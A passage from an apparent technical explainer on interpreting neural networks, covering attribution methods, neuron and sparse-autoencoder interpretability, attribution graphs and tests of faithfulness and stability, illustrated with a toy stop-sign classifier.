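This takes two forward passes, one per input, and one backward pass. With v′ = 0 it is activation times gradient with the sign reversed, so it has the same weakness. Under the cap, it predicts that removing the sticker neuron has no effect, when the true drop is 0.6. Averaging the gradient over several values between v and v′ fixes this. If the average is exact and only one unit changes, the estimate equals the patching result. A sensible approach is to shortlist units with the estimate and then patch them.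 Some anomaly detectors also use these estimates as input.

### What a unit responds to

Knowing that h2 contributed 1.5 is of little use unless we also know that h2 stands for a sticker. To find out what a unit stands for, researchers usually run the network over a large dataset and collect the inputs that activate the unit most. For h2, these would all be pictures with stickers. Language models have too many neurons for people to interpret by hand, so a second language model reads the collected passages and writes a short description of each neuron. To test the description, a model uses it to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

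The early results were poor. In the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata recalls starting such a project at OpenAI that in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) got much better results on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by having AI agents run experiments on each neuron before describing it. Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is easy, since even a vague description like "sports" separates football reports from most other writing.

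Their simulation test is harder to pass. They removed a neuron, then substituted activations that a model had predicted token by token from the neuron's description. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, which would be hard to do with a wrong idea of what the neurons respond to.

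The simulation result covers only strong activations, but h1 activates weakly in B. The pictures that activate h1 most are perfect red octagons, with an activation of 1. In B, a very red but barely octagonal object produces an activation of 0.2. The label "red octagon", based on the top examples, would overstate what B contains. Tigges and colleagues found that a neuron's strong activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%, account for most of its influence on the model and are also the easiest to describe. When an explanation relies on a weak activation, it also helps to look at examples with similar activations.

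What activates a neuron may also differ from what the neuron adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from an Anthropic research fellowship, describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automatic description of what activates this neuron does not mention "John", so someone relying on it would miss what the two prompts have in common. A neuron in such a model adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the model's running state, and the researchers examine that vector as well as the activating text.

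### Neurons that respond to something missing

Top-activating examples can't show which features suppress a neuron, however many examples we look at. Suppose the small network had another neuron, k = ReLU(r + o − 1 − s), which activates for red octagons *without* stickers. The pictures that activate k most are clean red octagons, which are also the pictures that activate h1 most, and they don't show that a sticker would turn k off. Attribution on those pictures doesn't show it either, because s is 0 there and gradient times input gives it 0.

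Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues call this an encoded absence in *What is Missing?* (March 2026). A neuron encodes the absence of a concept in a given input if adding the concept would lower the neuron's activation. Their motivating example is a classifier that recognises an Irish setter partly by the absence of a snout typical of other breeds. Encoding an absence requires only a negative weight from the neuron that detects the concept and some other source of positive input, and k has both.

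They propose two fixes, and both work on k. The first computes the attribution for a neuron or class on inputs from other classes, which may contain the missing feature. For a stickered octagon (1, 1, 0.5), gradient times input gives the sticker an attribution of −0.5. The second searches for the input that makes the neuron's sum before ReLU as low as possible. For k, this is a sticker with no redness or outline, which gives a sum of −2. The search has to use the sum before ReLU because ReLU turns every negative sum into 0.

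Hesse and colleagues tested the fixes on a network they built by hand to copy a motion detector in the fly's visual system that responds to rightward motion only when there is no leftward motion. Ordinary attributions and the most activating image patches showed only the rightward motion, while both fixes also showed the leftward motion that suppresses the output. Because they had built the network, they knew what a correct explanation should show, so the result is good evidence that the standard methods can miss an encoded absence. It is weaker evidence of how often this matters in trained networks, and they warn that a negative attribution can be noise and doesn't prove that the network encodes an absence.

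### Why many researchers stopped using neurons

Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to seemingly unrelated things. For example, one neuron in the image model InceptionV1 responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores each concept as a combination of neurons. This works reasonably well because few concepts occur at once.

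The small network shows why mixed units make an attribution less informative. Suppose it stored p = h1 + h2 and q = h1 − h2 in place of the two neurons. The score is then f = 1.75p + 0.25q, which has the same value as before on every input. The attributions to p and q are (1.75, 0.25) for A and (2.1, −0.2) for B. Both predictions now seem to come mainly from p, and the attributions for the octagon and the sticker are almost the same.

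A sparse autoencoder, like the one whose units Shu and colleagues ranked, tries to undo such mixing. It computes its units u from a layer's activations x and rebuilds the activations from them:

u = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), with x ≈ d + D·u

Training adjusts W, D and the constants b, c and d so that the rebuilt activations are accurate and few units are active at a time. On the mixed network, an autoencoder that learned the units (p + q)/2 and (p − q)/2 would recover h1 and h2. Under superposition, an autoencoder would need more units than there are neurons.

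Anthropic later scaled the method from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, and found a unit for the Golden Gate Bridge. Boosting that unit made Claude mention the bridge even when it was irrelevant. Because this is an intervention, it is better evidence of the unit's meaning than a list of passages that activate it.

A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to produce a layer's output from the layer's input through sparse units, rather than reconstructing the layer's activations. It can therefore replace the layer's computation, which makes it possible to follow units from one layer to the next.

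Both only approximate the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is two years old and relies on extrapolated scaling curves, but it shows why a seemingly small rise in error may reflect a large loss of capability. Autoencoders trained on networks with random weights can also score well on the common summary measures, so a good score doesn't prove that a unit represents something the network learned. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starts also learn partly different units.

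### One attribution graph, step by step

An attribution graph applies attribution repeatedly, tracing the output back to the units that drove it, those units back to the ones that drove them, and so on to the prompt. For B, a graph of the small network would have arrows of 0.9 from redness and 0.3 from outline into h1's sum, an arrow of 1 from the sticker into h2's sum, and arrows of 0.4 from h1 and 1.5 from h2 into the score.

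Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or linked Dallas to Austin directly because the two names often occur together.

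The researchers first replaced the layers that contain Haiku's neurons with a cross-layer transcoder, which had 30 million units that each read from one layer and can write to all later ones. For this one prompt, they then held the attention weights at their values from Haiku's own run and added a correction at every layer and token, equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and the real layer's output. The corrected substitute gives exactly Haiku's output on the prompt, and the input to each unit is a sum of contributions from earlier units. The size of an arrow is the source unit's activation times the weight that connects it to the target.

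Next they removed units with little effect on the answer and grouped by hand those that seemed to mean the same thing. In the remaining graph, one group of units pushes the model to say "Austin". Arrows lead into it from a group about Texas, from a group that promotes the names of capitals, and directly from "Dallas". The arrows into the Texas group come from "Dallas", and those into the capitals group come from the word "capital". Haiku therefore seems to have used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

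The graph was only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it on that model. They traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of units for California. When they suppressed the Texas units on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, Haiku output "Sacramento". A mere association between Dallas and Austin could not have produced this answer. Swapping in units for other places, such as Georgia, also produced the matching capitals.

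The corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have arrows going out but none coming in, because nobody knows what they are made of. Suppose a transcoder for the small network had rebuilt B's neurons as (0.1, 1) instead of (0.2, 1). Its units would account for 1.7 of the score, and an error node would supply the other 0.2. The total would be right, but 11% of it would be unexplained. Such gaps are large in practice. In the accompanying methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model without corrections, and its most likely next token matched the model's only about half the time. Holding the attention weights fixed leaves another gap, since the graph can't show why the model attended to "Dallas". Lindsey and colleagues said that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published cases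 are successes from a larger set of attempts.

Input attribution could not have produced some of those successes. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the same researchers asked Claude to continue a poem whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before Claude began the second line, candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active inside the model, and Claude ended that line with "rabbit". A heat map over the prompt could not have shown this, because "rabbit" was not in the prompt.

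### Circuits made of plain neurons

Transcoder units leave much unexplained, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares them directly with neurons. A circuit here is a small set of units that is enough to produce a behaviour. The behaviour tested was subject-verb agreement. Given "The parents", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "are" to "is", and harder versions put other words between the subject and its verb. The metric was the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. The baseline for each sentence was the same sentence with its subject switched between singular and plural.

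For each type of unit, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to rank units by attribution, then tested the top-ranked ones (the circuit) on 40 new pairs. To measure faithfulness, they set every unit outside the circuit to its average activation and calculated the fraction of the score that remained, which is 1 for a perfect circuit. To measure completeness, they set the units in the circuit to their averages instead, and the remaining fraction is 0 for a perfect circuit. Completeness in this sense is different from attributions adding up to the score. For B, with zeros in place of averages, the circuit consisting of h2 alone would score 1.5/1.9 = 0.79 on faithfulness and 0.4/1.9 = 0.21 on completeness.

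Earlier comparisons had found that neurons performed much worse than autoencoder units, and Arora and colleagues traced the gap to two choices. One was where to measure the neurons' activations. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, a matrix mixes the activations of a layer's neurons into a shorter list of numbers before they reach the rest of the model. Earlier work had used those mixed numbers, which resemble p and q in the small network. Using the neurons' own activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

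That still left neurons somewhat behind, and the rest of the gap came from the attribution method. Integrated gradients are noisy in deep networks, and the researchers approximated them with ten backward passes. They switched to RelP, which needs only one. RelP takes the gradient through a simplified copy of the network in which the attention weights, the scaling factors and the gating part of each neuron's function stay fixed at their values for the current input. Where two changing quantities multiply each other, it halves the gradient, so that neither is credited with the whole product. The method comes from relevance propagation and behaves like it, so on the capped version of B it would give (0.21, 0.79) where the gradient gives nothing. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. The change slightly helped autoencoder units trained on the outputs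 of the neuron layers and did not help those trained on the model's running state.

The researchers used RelP's simplified copy of the model only to choose neurons, and ran the tests on the original model. They found the same pattern when they used a baseline of zero instead of partner sentences, and additional results on two Gemma models were consistent with it. The evidence is narrower than the title suggests, because agreement is a simple, templated task in which the two candidate answers are known beforehand, and the researchers tested only one public set of autoencoders. Better autoencoders might do better. Arora and colleagues also tried the harder task from the Dallas example. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by altering those neurons' activations. This reproduces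 the main point of the Dallas graph without a transcoder, and so without the error nodes that come with one.

### Whether neurons are readable

A small circuit of neurons is useful for explanation only if people can tell what each neuron does, and Cammarata argues that people mostly can. In most current language models, a neuron multiplies two sums, one of which works as a gate, so its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole" and estimates from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

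On this account, the cat-and-car neuron responds to V-shaped contours, which cat faces and car fronts share. Other neurons start responding to related inputs during training. For example, one that responded to "iy" came to respond to "diy" and then to "do it yourself". Cammarata also reports that ordinary architectural improvements made 99 to 100% of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer easy to interpret, up from almost none, with the same size and training data.

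Cammarata acknowledges that much depends on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's standard is too low and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. The 1.7% and 90% figures are also not directly comparable, as thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything*. A fairer comparison uses GPT-2 XL, the model from the 2023 project. Cammarata's new figure for that model is about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is still a very large increase for the same network, though the criteria changed along with the tools.

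Researchers also disagree about how many neurons one has to read. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the parts of their model that specialise in particular tokens, set the rest to zero, and saw the model's loss rise by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured the share of neurons that 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, that share falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed per token rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Goodfire model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share is about 18% when one includes a component that their test left untouched.

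Preserving the model's whole prediction at one token, including the probabilities of words it would never choose, takes 286,000 neurons, too many for anyone to read. The subject-verb agreement circuits needed only about 200 because they had to account for a single difference between two scores. Explaining one prediction is closer to the second case, but we don't yet know how much the number grows for outputs less simple than "is" or "are".

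The most relevant figure for explaining a single prediction comes from Shone and Dunlap, who measured what neurons contribute to the output, not everything that can activate them. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts *at the same time* in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. Patching one neuron at a time can therefore show little effect even when a group of them matters, as it did for the octagon neuron under the cap.

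Neurons also did reasonably well in practical use. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, with no further training. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did.

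A neuron with several meanings causes less trouble when explaining one prediction than when comparing it with others. If the prompt is about the Gospels, anyone can see which "John" the Llama neuron contributed. But a table of stored activations would show the same neuron active for a question about the password cracker and a question about the Gospel's author, so a program that checked only that neuron would treat each question as a precedent for the other.

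## Checking that an attribution reflects what the model computes

Gradient times input assigns 2.4 to B's red octagon and 1.5 to its sticker. A heat map of these scores would look right to most people, because they expect a stop-sign detector to rely on the octagon. The explanation is plausible, meaning that it matches what a person expects. But it isn't faithful to what the network computes, because only 0.4 of B's 1.9 comes from the octagon.

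Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that agreement with human judgement shows only that an attribution is plausible. They imagine a cancer detector trained on X-rays from a general hospital and from a cancer centre that prints a timestamp on its images. A map that highlights the tumour would satisfy a doctor even if the model relied on the timestamp. Many evaluations still score a saliency map by its overlap with the object that people expect to matter. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) note in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* that a model might recognise a baseball bat from the hitter and the glove, and that a map correctly showing this would get a low score.

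A useful check compares the attribution with the model. Researchers do this by randomising the model's weights, deleting features, planting a known cause, or changing units inside the network.

### Randomising the weights

If a saliency map depends on what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised the weights of image classifiers one layer at a time, starting at the output, and compared each new map with the original. They also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised the labels of more than 95% of the training images, then compared the resulting maps with those from normally trained networks.

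Maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM changed a good deal when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, stayed almost the same even when every layer was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. People found them convincing partly because they traced the outlines of objects.

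In maps made with integrated gradients and gradient times input, a bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomized, but the signs of the attributions no longer matched the originals. The small network shows how this happens. Suppose random output weights of −1 and −2 replace 2 and 1.5. Integrated gradients then changes B's attributions from (0.3, 0.1, 1.5) to (−0.15, −0.05, −2). The signs flip, but the order by absolute value stays the same, and redness still gets three times as much as outline because that ratio comes from the input. A heat map of absolute values would therefore look much the same as before.

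Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, collect several criticisms of the test, most from work by Binder and colleagues. Taking absolute values discards the signs, which can be the part that changes. Randomising from the output down leaves the lower layers intact, so in the example above h1 still detects the octagon and h2 still detects the sticker, and a faithful map should still show both. The similarity measures also favour noisy methods. Two maps of random static hardly resemble each other, so a method that produces static seems very sensitive to the weights.

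Hedström and colleagues propose two repairs. One averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing, and randomises from the bottom up. This lowered the scores of gradient-based methods most, though it narrowed the largest gap between methods only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other repair drops the comparison between maps. It measures how disordered a map is, using the entropy ξ of a histogram of its attributions, and calculates the relative rise once the whole network is random:

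(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

This version ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random attributions scored lower than in the original test, though in some settings Grad-CAM or a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scored lower still. In a separate check of the tests' reliability, all three versions scored between about 0.5 and 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

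The rankings are too unstable to use for choosing between methods. Hedström and colleagues also found that every method they tried produced at least somewhat different maps when the weights changed, so the test rules out fewer methods than it seemed to in 2018. A pass means only that the map depends on the weights. Gradient times input passes easily on the small network but still ranks redness first on B.

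### Deleting the top-ranked features

Deletion checks the attribution for one prediction. It sets the top-ranked feature to its baseline value, then the next, and records the score after each step. If the ranking is faithful, the score should fall quickly. On B, gradient times input ranks redness first, and deleting redness lowers the score from 1.9 to 1.5. Integrated gradients ranks the sticker first, and deleting only the sticker lowers the score from 1.9 to 0.4.

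Also deleting features in the opposite order, starting with the lowest-ranked, gives a fuller test, because removing those features should lower the score only slightly. The last column below is the average gap between the two sequences of scores, divided by 1.9.

| Ranking of B's features | Scores, highest-ranked deleted first | Scores, lowest-ranked deleted first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input: r, s, o | 1.5, 0, 0 | 1.5, 0, 0 | 0 |
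| Integrated gradients: s, r, o | 0.4, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 0.46 |

A random ranking has an average gap of 0, so gradient times input does no better than chance here.

The test can wrongly fail a good attribution when features are redundant, like the two stickers that made occlusion fail. Zhou and colleagues note that whichever feature is deleted first then appears useless. The value that replaces a deleted feature also has to match the attribution's baseline. With input A as the baseline, integrated gradients gives B's outline −1.4, and setting the outline to A's value raises the score by 1.4. Setting it to 0 instead lowers the score by 0.4, which would make a correct attribution look wrong.

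Deleting pixels to test an attribution creates inputs unlike those the network was trained on. A photograph with a third of its pixels blacked out may get a low score because it is unusual, whichever pixels are missing. Blacking out pixels can also leave information behind. For example, blacking out exactly the pixels of an octagon leaves its shape visible.

#### Retraining after deletion

Deleting pixels produces images unlike those the model was trained on. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to avoid this problem. ROAR deletes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset and trains a new model on the modified images. If the attribution found the important pixels, the new model should be much less accurate. Many popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

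*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025; AAAI 2026) reproduced this result on three small image datasets and argued that the test was at fault. ROAR measures whether any useful information is left in the data, but an attribution describes what one model used. Suppose every stop sign in the training set had both an octagon and a sticker, and the network learned to use only the sticker. An attribution to the sticker would be correct, but a network retrained without stickers could learn the octagon and be just as accurate, so the attribution would appear worthless.

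Their other explanation is that ROAR deletes the pixels with the highest attributions first, so pixels with strongly negative attributions remain, and these often lie on the object itself. Attributing the probability of a class instead of its score can produce such negative attributions. Suppose the sticker adds 1.5 to the "stop sign" score and 3 to the "speed limit" score. It then lowers the probability of "stop sign", so its attribution for that probability is negative even though it raised the score. ROAR therefore leaves the sticker in the image, and the retrained network can use it.

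Cai and colleagues therefore keep the top-ranked pixels instead of removing them, and count high accuracy after retraining as success. To save time, they also tried retraining only the final layer, on 10% of the data for 10% of the usual training rounds, which was about 100 times faster. Integrated gradients now ranked first on all three datasets, ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

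This result is weaker support for integrated gradients than it looks. The researchers expected the method to perform best on theoretical grounds and took its success as a sign that the new test works, so the same result cannot also be independent evidence for the method. They also blanked pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses. The method's failure with a transformer is more informative. On ImageNet, the area between the accuracy curves for keeping and for removing top-ranked pixels was 21.5 for integrated gradients with a convolutional network, but 3.3 with a transformer, where its curves were almost the same as those for random pixels. Averaging integrated gradients over noisy copies of the input gave about 30 with both networks.

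One possible cause is cancellation. For f = (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the gradient is 0 all along the straight line from the baseline to the input, so both features get an attribution of 0, even though setting either one to 0 changes the output from 0 to 1.

#### Replacing features instead of blanking them

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) replaces features with values from an adversarial version of the input, instead of blanking them. The adversarial version is the same input with small changes chosen to make the model fail. *AIM* sets the limit on the size of these changes so that replacing every feature lowers the model's accuracy to chance. It then replaces features in order of rank, once from the top and once from the bottom, and compares the two curves.

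They compared adversarial replacement with setting values to zero and with filling gaps from neighbouring values, using images, audio and recordings of brain activity. In all six kinds of data that they summarise, the best-scoring attribution method under adversarial replacement differed from the best under either of the other techniques. Adversarial replacement also gave the most consistent rankings from the two deletion orders in 30 of 48 configurations, compared with 10 for filling and 8 for zeros. For images alone, it led filling by only 5 configurations to 4. As Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge, consistent rankings are not necessarily accurate.

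Adversarial replacement also measures something slightly different from deletion. Suppose the adversarial version of B is (0.7, 0.1, 0.8), with each feature moved 0.2 in the direction that lowers the score. Replacing redness alone switches h1 off and lowers the score by 0.4, while replacing the sticker alone lowers it by 0.3, so a ranking with redness first would do better on the test. If features could move by as much as 0.5, replacing the sticker would lower the score by 0.75, and the sticker would come first again. The limit on the changes partly determines whether the test measures what a feature contributed or how easily a small change to it disturbs the output.

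### Planting a known cause

The tests so far don't compare the attribution with a known correct answer. To get one, researchers can build a dataset in which only one cue predicts the label and train a model on it. They can then check whether the attribution identifies that cue.

Testing attributions with a planted cue is difficult because the model may ignore the cue. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier benchmark in which the background perfectly predicted whether a picture showed a dog or a bird. A model trained on it was highly accurate when given only the background and also when given only the animal, so it was unclear which one a correct attribution should highlight.

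One study checked attributions by assigning new labels at random, so that nothing in the original images predicted them, and then altering the images according to the new label, for example by adding a watermark to one class. Any model that is much more accurate than chance must be using the alteration. A model that guessed would get 95% of the study's 200 test images right less than once in 10⁴⁰ tries. The region that counts as correct for an attribution has to include every place where an alteration could appear, because the model may rely on the absence of a watermark.

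They trained 100 image classifiers in this way on pairs of similar bird species, with alterations such as blurring, a change of hue or a watermark, and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. For these classifiers, nearly all of the attribution should fall inside the altered region. SHAP did best of the five methods. When the altered region covered 40% of the image, an average of 69% of SHAP's attribution fell inside it, compared with 40% for a random map. SHAP did better on more visible alterations, but people most need help with the ones they can't easily see.

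Attention weights did worse on text. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was over 97% accurate, so it must have relied on the articles. Yet the articles, which made up 7.9% of the words, received only 8.6% of the attention.

Kim and colleagues varied how complicated the model's reasoning was. They drew small white boxes and letters on a black background and chose the labels so that a network had to use either one object or a combination, such as "positive only if both boxes are present". They confirmed that each network had learned the intended rule, then checked the results of ten attribution methods against it. Most did reasonably well when one object decided the label. With combinations, none reached the researchers' threshold for overlap with the correct objects,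 though three narrowly passed on average on a second measure, the share of attribution falling on those objects. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so its maps would not have shown a user which rule the network followed. Using photographs of baseball stadiums as the background lowered the scores further.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted triggers like those in *BadNets*. One was a smiley emoji patch that made a classifier label 95.8% of the images containing it as a bullfrog. They ran 16 attribution methods on two networks, using images with such patches, and measured how well each attribution map correlated with the patch's position. They compared the methods with a plain edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though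 five other methods, including LIME and a sampled version of Shapley values, were modestly better on average.

The comparison suits occlusion because occlusion removes compact patches, and the trigger is a compact patch that acts alone. Casper and colleagues warn that occlusion works poorly on very small features, very large ones and sets of features. A map that marks only one corner of the patch also gets a lower correlation, even if that corner would be enough to alert a person. They also object that, as a way of finding bugs, attribution can reveal a trigger only in an image that already contains it. That matters less for explaining a single prediction, since the image contains whatever caused it.

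Finding a planted cue shows that a method can find that kind of cue in that kind of model. A model trained normally may rely on many weak cues, and the method may not find those. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a cue known to decide the output can't be trusted to find an unknown one. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing the chosen method before explaining the real model, by training a model that has to use a known feature and seeing whether the method highlights it.

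### Intervening on internal units

An attribution to internal units implies a prediction about how changing them will affect the output. For B, setting h1 to 0 lowers the score by 0.4 and setting h2 to 0 lowers it by 1.5, which matches their attributions. The same runs can test an attribution to the input without altering the picture. Gradient times input gives the octagon an attribution of 2.4, but the octagon affects the score only through h1, and setting h1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.4.

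Swapping in a different value is often a stronger test than switching a unit off. Switching a unit off can damage the network, and a damaged network can give a wrong answer for many reasons, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that the attribution was right. The Texas and California swap was the stronger kind of test, because random damage would be very unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

Redundancy can hide a unit's role, as it did for h1 under the cap, so groups of units are worth testing as well as single ones. No one can test every group in a large network, so researchers usually test the group the attribution selected, as they did with the subject-verb circuits.

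Changed activations can also be as unnatural as blanked pixels. Copying a unit's value from another real input helps, although the resulting combination of activations may still not have occurred in training. For example, patching A's h1 into B raises the score to 3.5. Otherwise, only a perfect octagon with a full sticker gets that score, and the training set may contain no such sign.

A successful intervention confirms that the unit had the claimed effect, but not that the unit's label is correct. Switching off h2 shows that h2 contributed 1.5, but it would not reveal whether h2 also responds to yellow leaves.

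### What a complete attribution cannot tell

Some attribution methods can't answer certain questions even when the attributions are calculated exactly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness here is the adding-up property of integrated gradients, not the circuit measure. Linearity means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

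The theorem concerns small changes in a feature from its current value. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a doctor may want to know whether the pixels of a watermark affect a diagnosis. Each function below takes a single feature x, with a current value of 1 and a baseline of 0, and can be built from one or two neurons.

| Function | f(0) | f(1) | Attribution to x | Effect of raising x slightly above 1 |
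|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | score rises |
| 2x − 2·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | no change |
| 4x − 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) | 0 | 1 | 1 | score falls |

Completeness requires the attribution to be f(1) − f(0) = 1 in every row, so the attribution alone doesn't distinguish the rows.

The general proof assumes that the baseline gives some weight to values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-black image or a varied training set does. It also assumes that the family of possible models can combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can. Under these assumptions, for any attribution value and any local behaviour, some model in the family has both.

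It follows that no rule for reading the attributions can beat guessing on every model. In the paper's terms, sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. For the worst models in the family, the theorem gives:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip, with 0.5 for each, already reaches this limit.

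This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all cases, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at identifying the features the output was most sensitive to. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets. Every method was near chance on images, but that result is less relevant to practical use because the researchers treated single pixels as features, while people usually look at regions.

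The theorem does not rule out other uses of attribution. When a feature acts alone, a complete and linear attribution gives exactly the effect of setting that feature to its baseline. The sticker's attribution of 1.5 is therefore how much the score would fall without the sticker. It is a poor guide to the effect of making the sticker slightly smaller, for which the gradient is the right tool. Reducing B's redness by 0.1 lowers the score by 0.2, while reducing the sticker by 0.1 lowers it by only 0.15, even though the sticker contributed far more to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always correctly predicts the effect of such changes if they are small enough. A separate theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) concerns correlated features and applies even to very simple functions.

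For changes of moderate size, they recommend running the model on many altered inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than the feature does, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in one feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, n random trials detect such an effect with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6ⁿ, so five trials give at least 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together, reaching roughly 20,000 for ten features.

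### Images, tables and language models

| Test | Images | Tables | Language models | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | Useful, because maps can look right by copying outlines | Less needed, since there is no picture to copy | Possible, but the studies above used image classifiers | The map depends on the weights |
| Delete or replace features | Works best on regions with realistic replacements | Use values from real rows, because a zero may be impossible | Works best on whole sentences | These features affected this output, given this replacement |
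| Plant a known cause | Well developed | Easy to build | Requires further training of the model | The method can find this kind of cause |
| Intervene on units | Possible | Possible | The most direct evidence so far | These units had the claimed effect on this input |
| Query the model directly | Expensive for many pixels | Best choice for a few columns | Suits short prompts or a few sentences | The measured answer to one specific question |

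Most of the evidence on testing attributions comes from image classifiers. Zhou and colleagues tested text models, but these were small networks trained to classify reviews, and Hsieh and colleagues say they have not tried language models. Because a language model may also have learned a fact in training, deleting the sentence that states it is a weak test. A user can change the sentence instead, for example by replacing 1997 with 1996 in the passage about the Cassini probe. If the model answers 1996, it used the passage. If it still answers 1997, an attribution that credits mainly the passage is probably wrong.

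## Measuring how much an attribution changes when it should not

Suppose a camera takes two photographs of the same road sign a moment apart. Both show a weak outline, o = 0.3, and a full sticker, s = 1, but the redness is 0.71 in one and 0.69 in the other. The small network's "stop sign" score barely changes, but one of the two attribution methods below gives the two photographs very different attributions.

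| r | Score f | Gradient times input: r, o, s | Integrated gradients: r, o, s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.52 | 1.42, 0.60, 1.5 | 0.014, 0.006, 1.5 |
| 0.69 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 1.5 | 0, 0, 1.5 |

The octagon neuron h1 contributed 0.02 to one photograph's score and nothing to the other's, but gradient times input made it look as if the network relied heavily on redness in one photograph and ignored it in the other.

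An attribution is stable if it stays nearly the same under changes that should not matter, such as a slightly different input, a second run of a method that uses random sampling, a retrained model, or a retrained dictionary of internal features. People also compare different methods on one prediction, but that is a separate kind of difference. Each source of difference needs its own measurement, because a combined figure does not show what to fix.

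### A small change to the input

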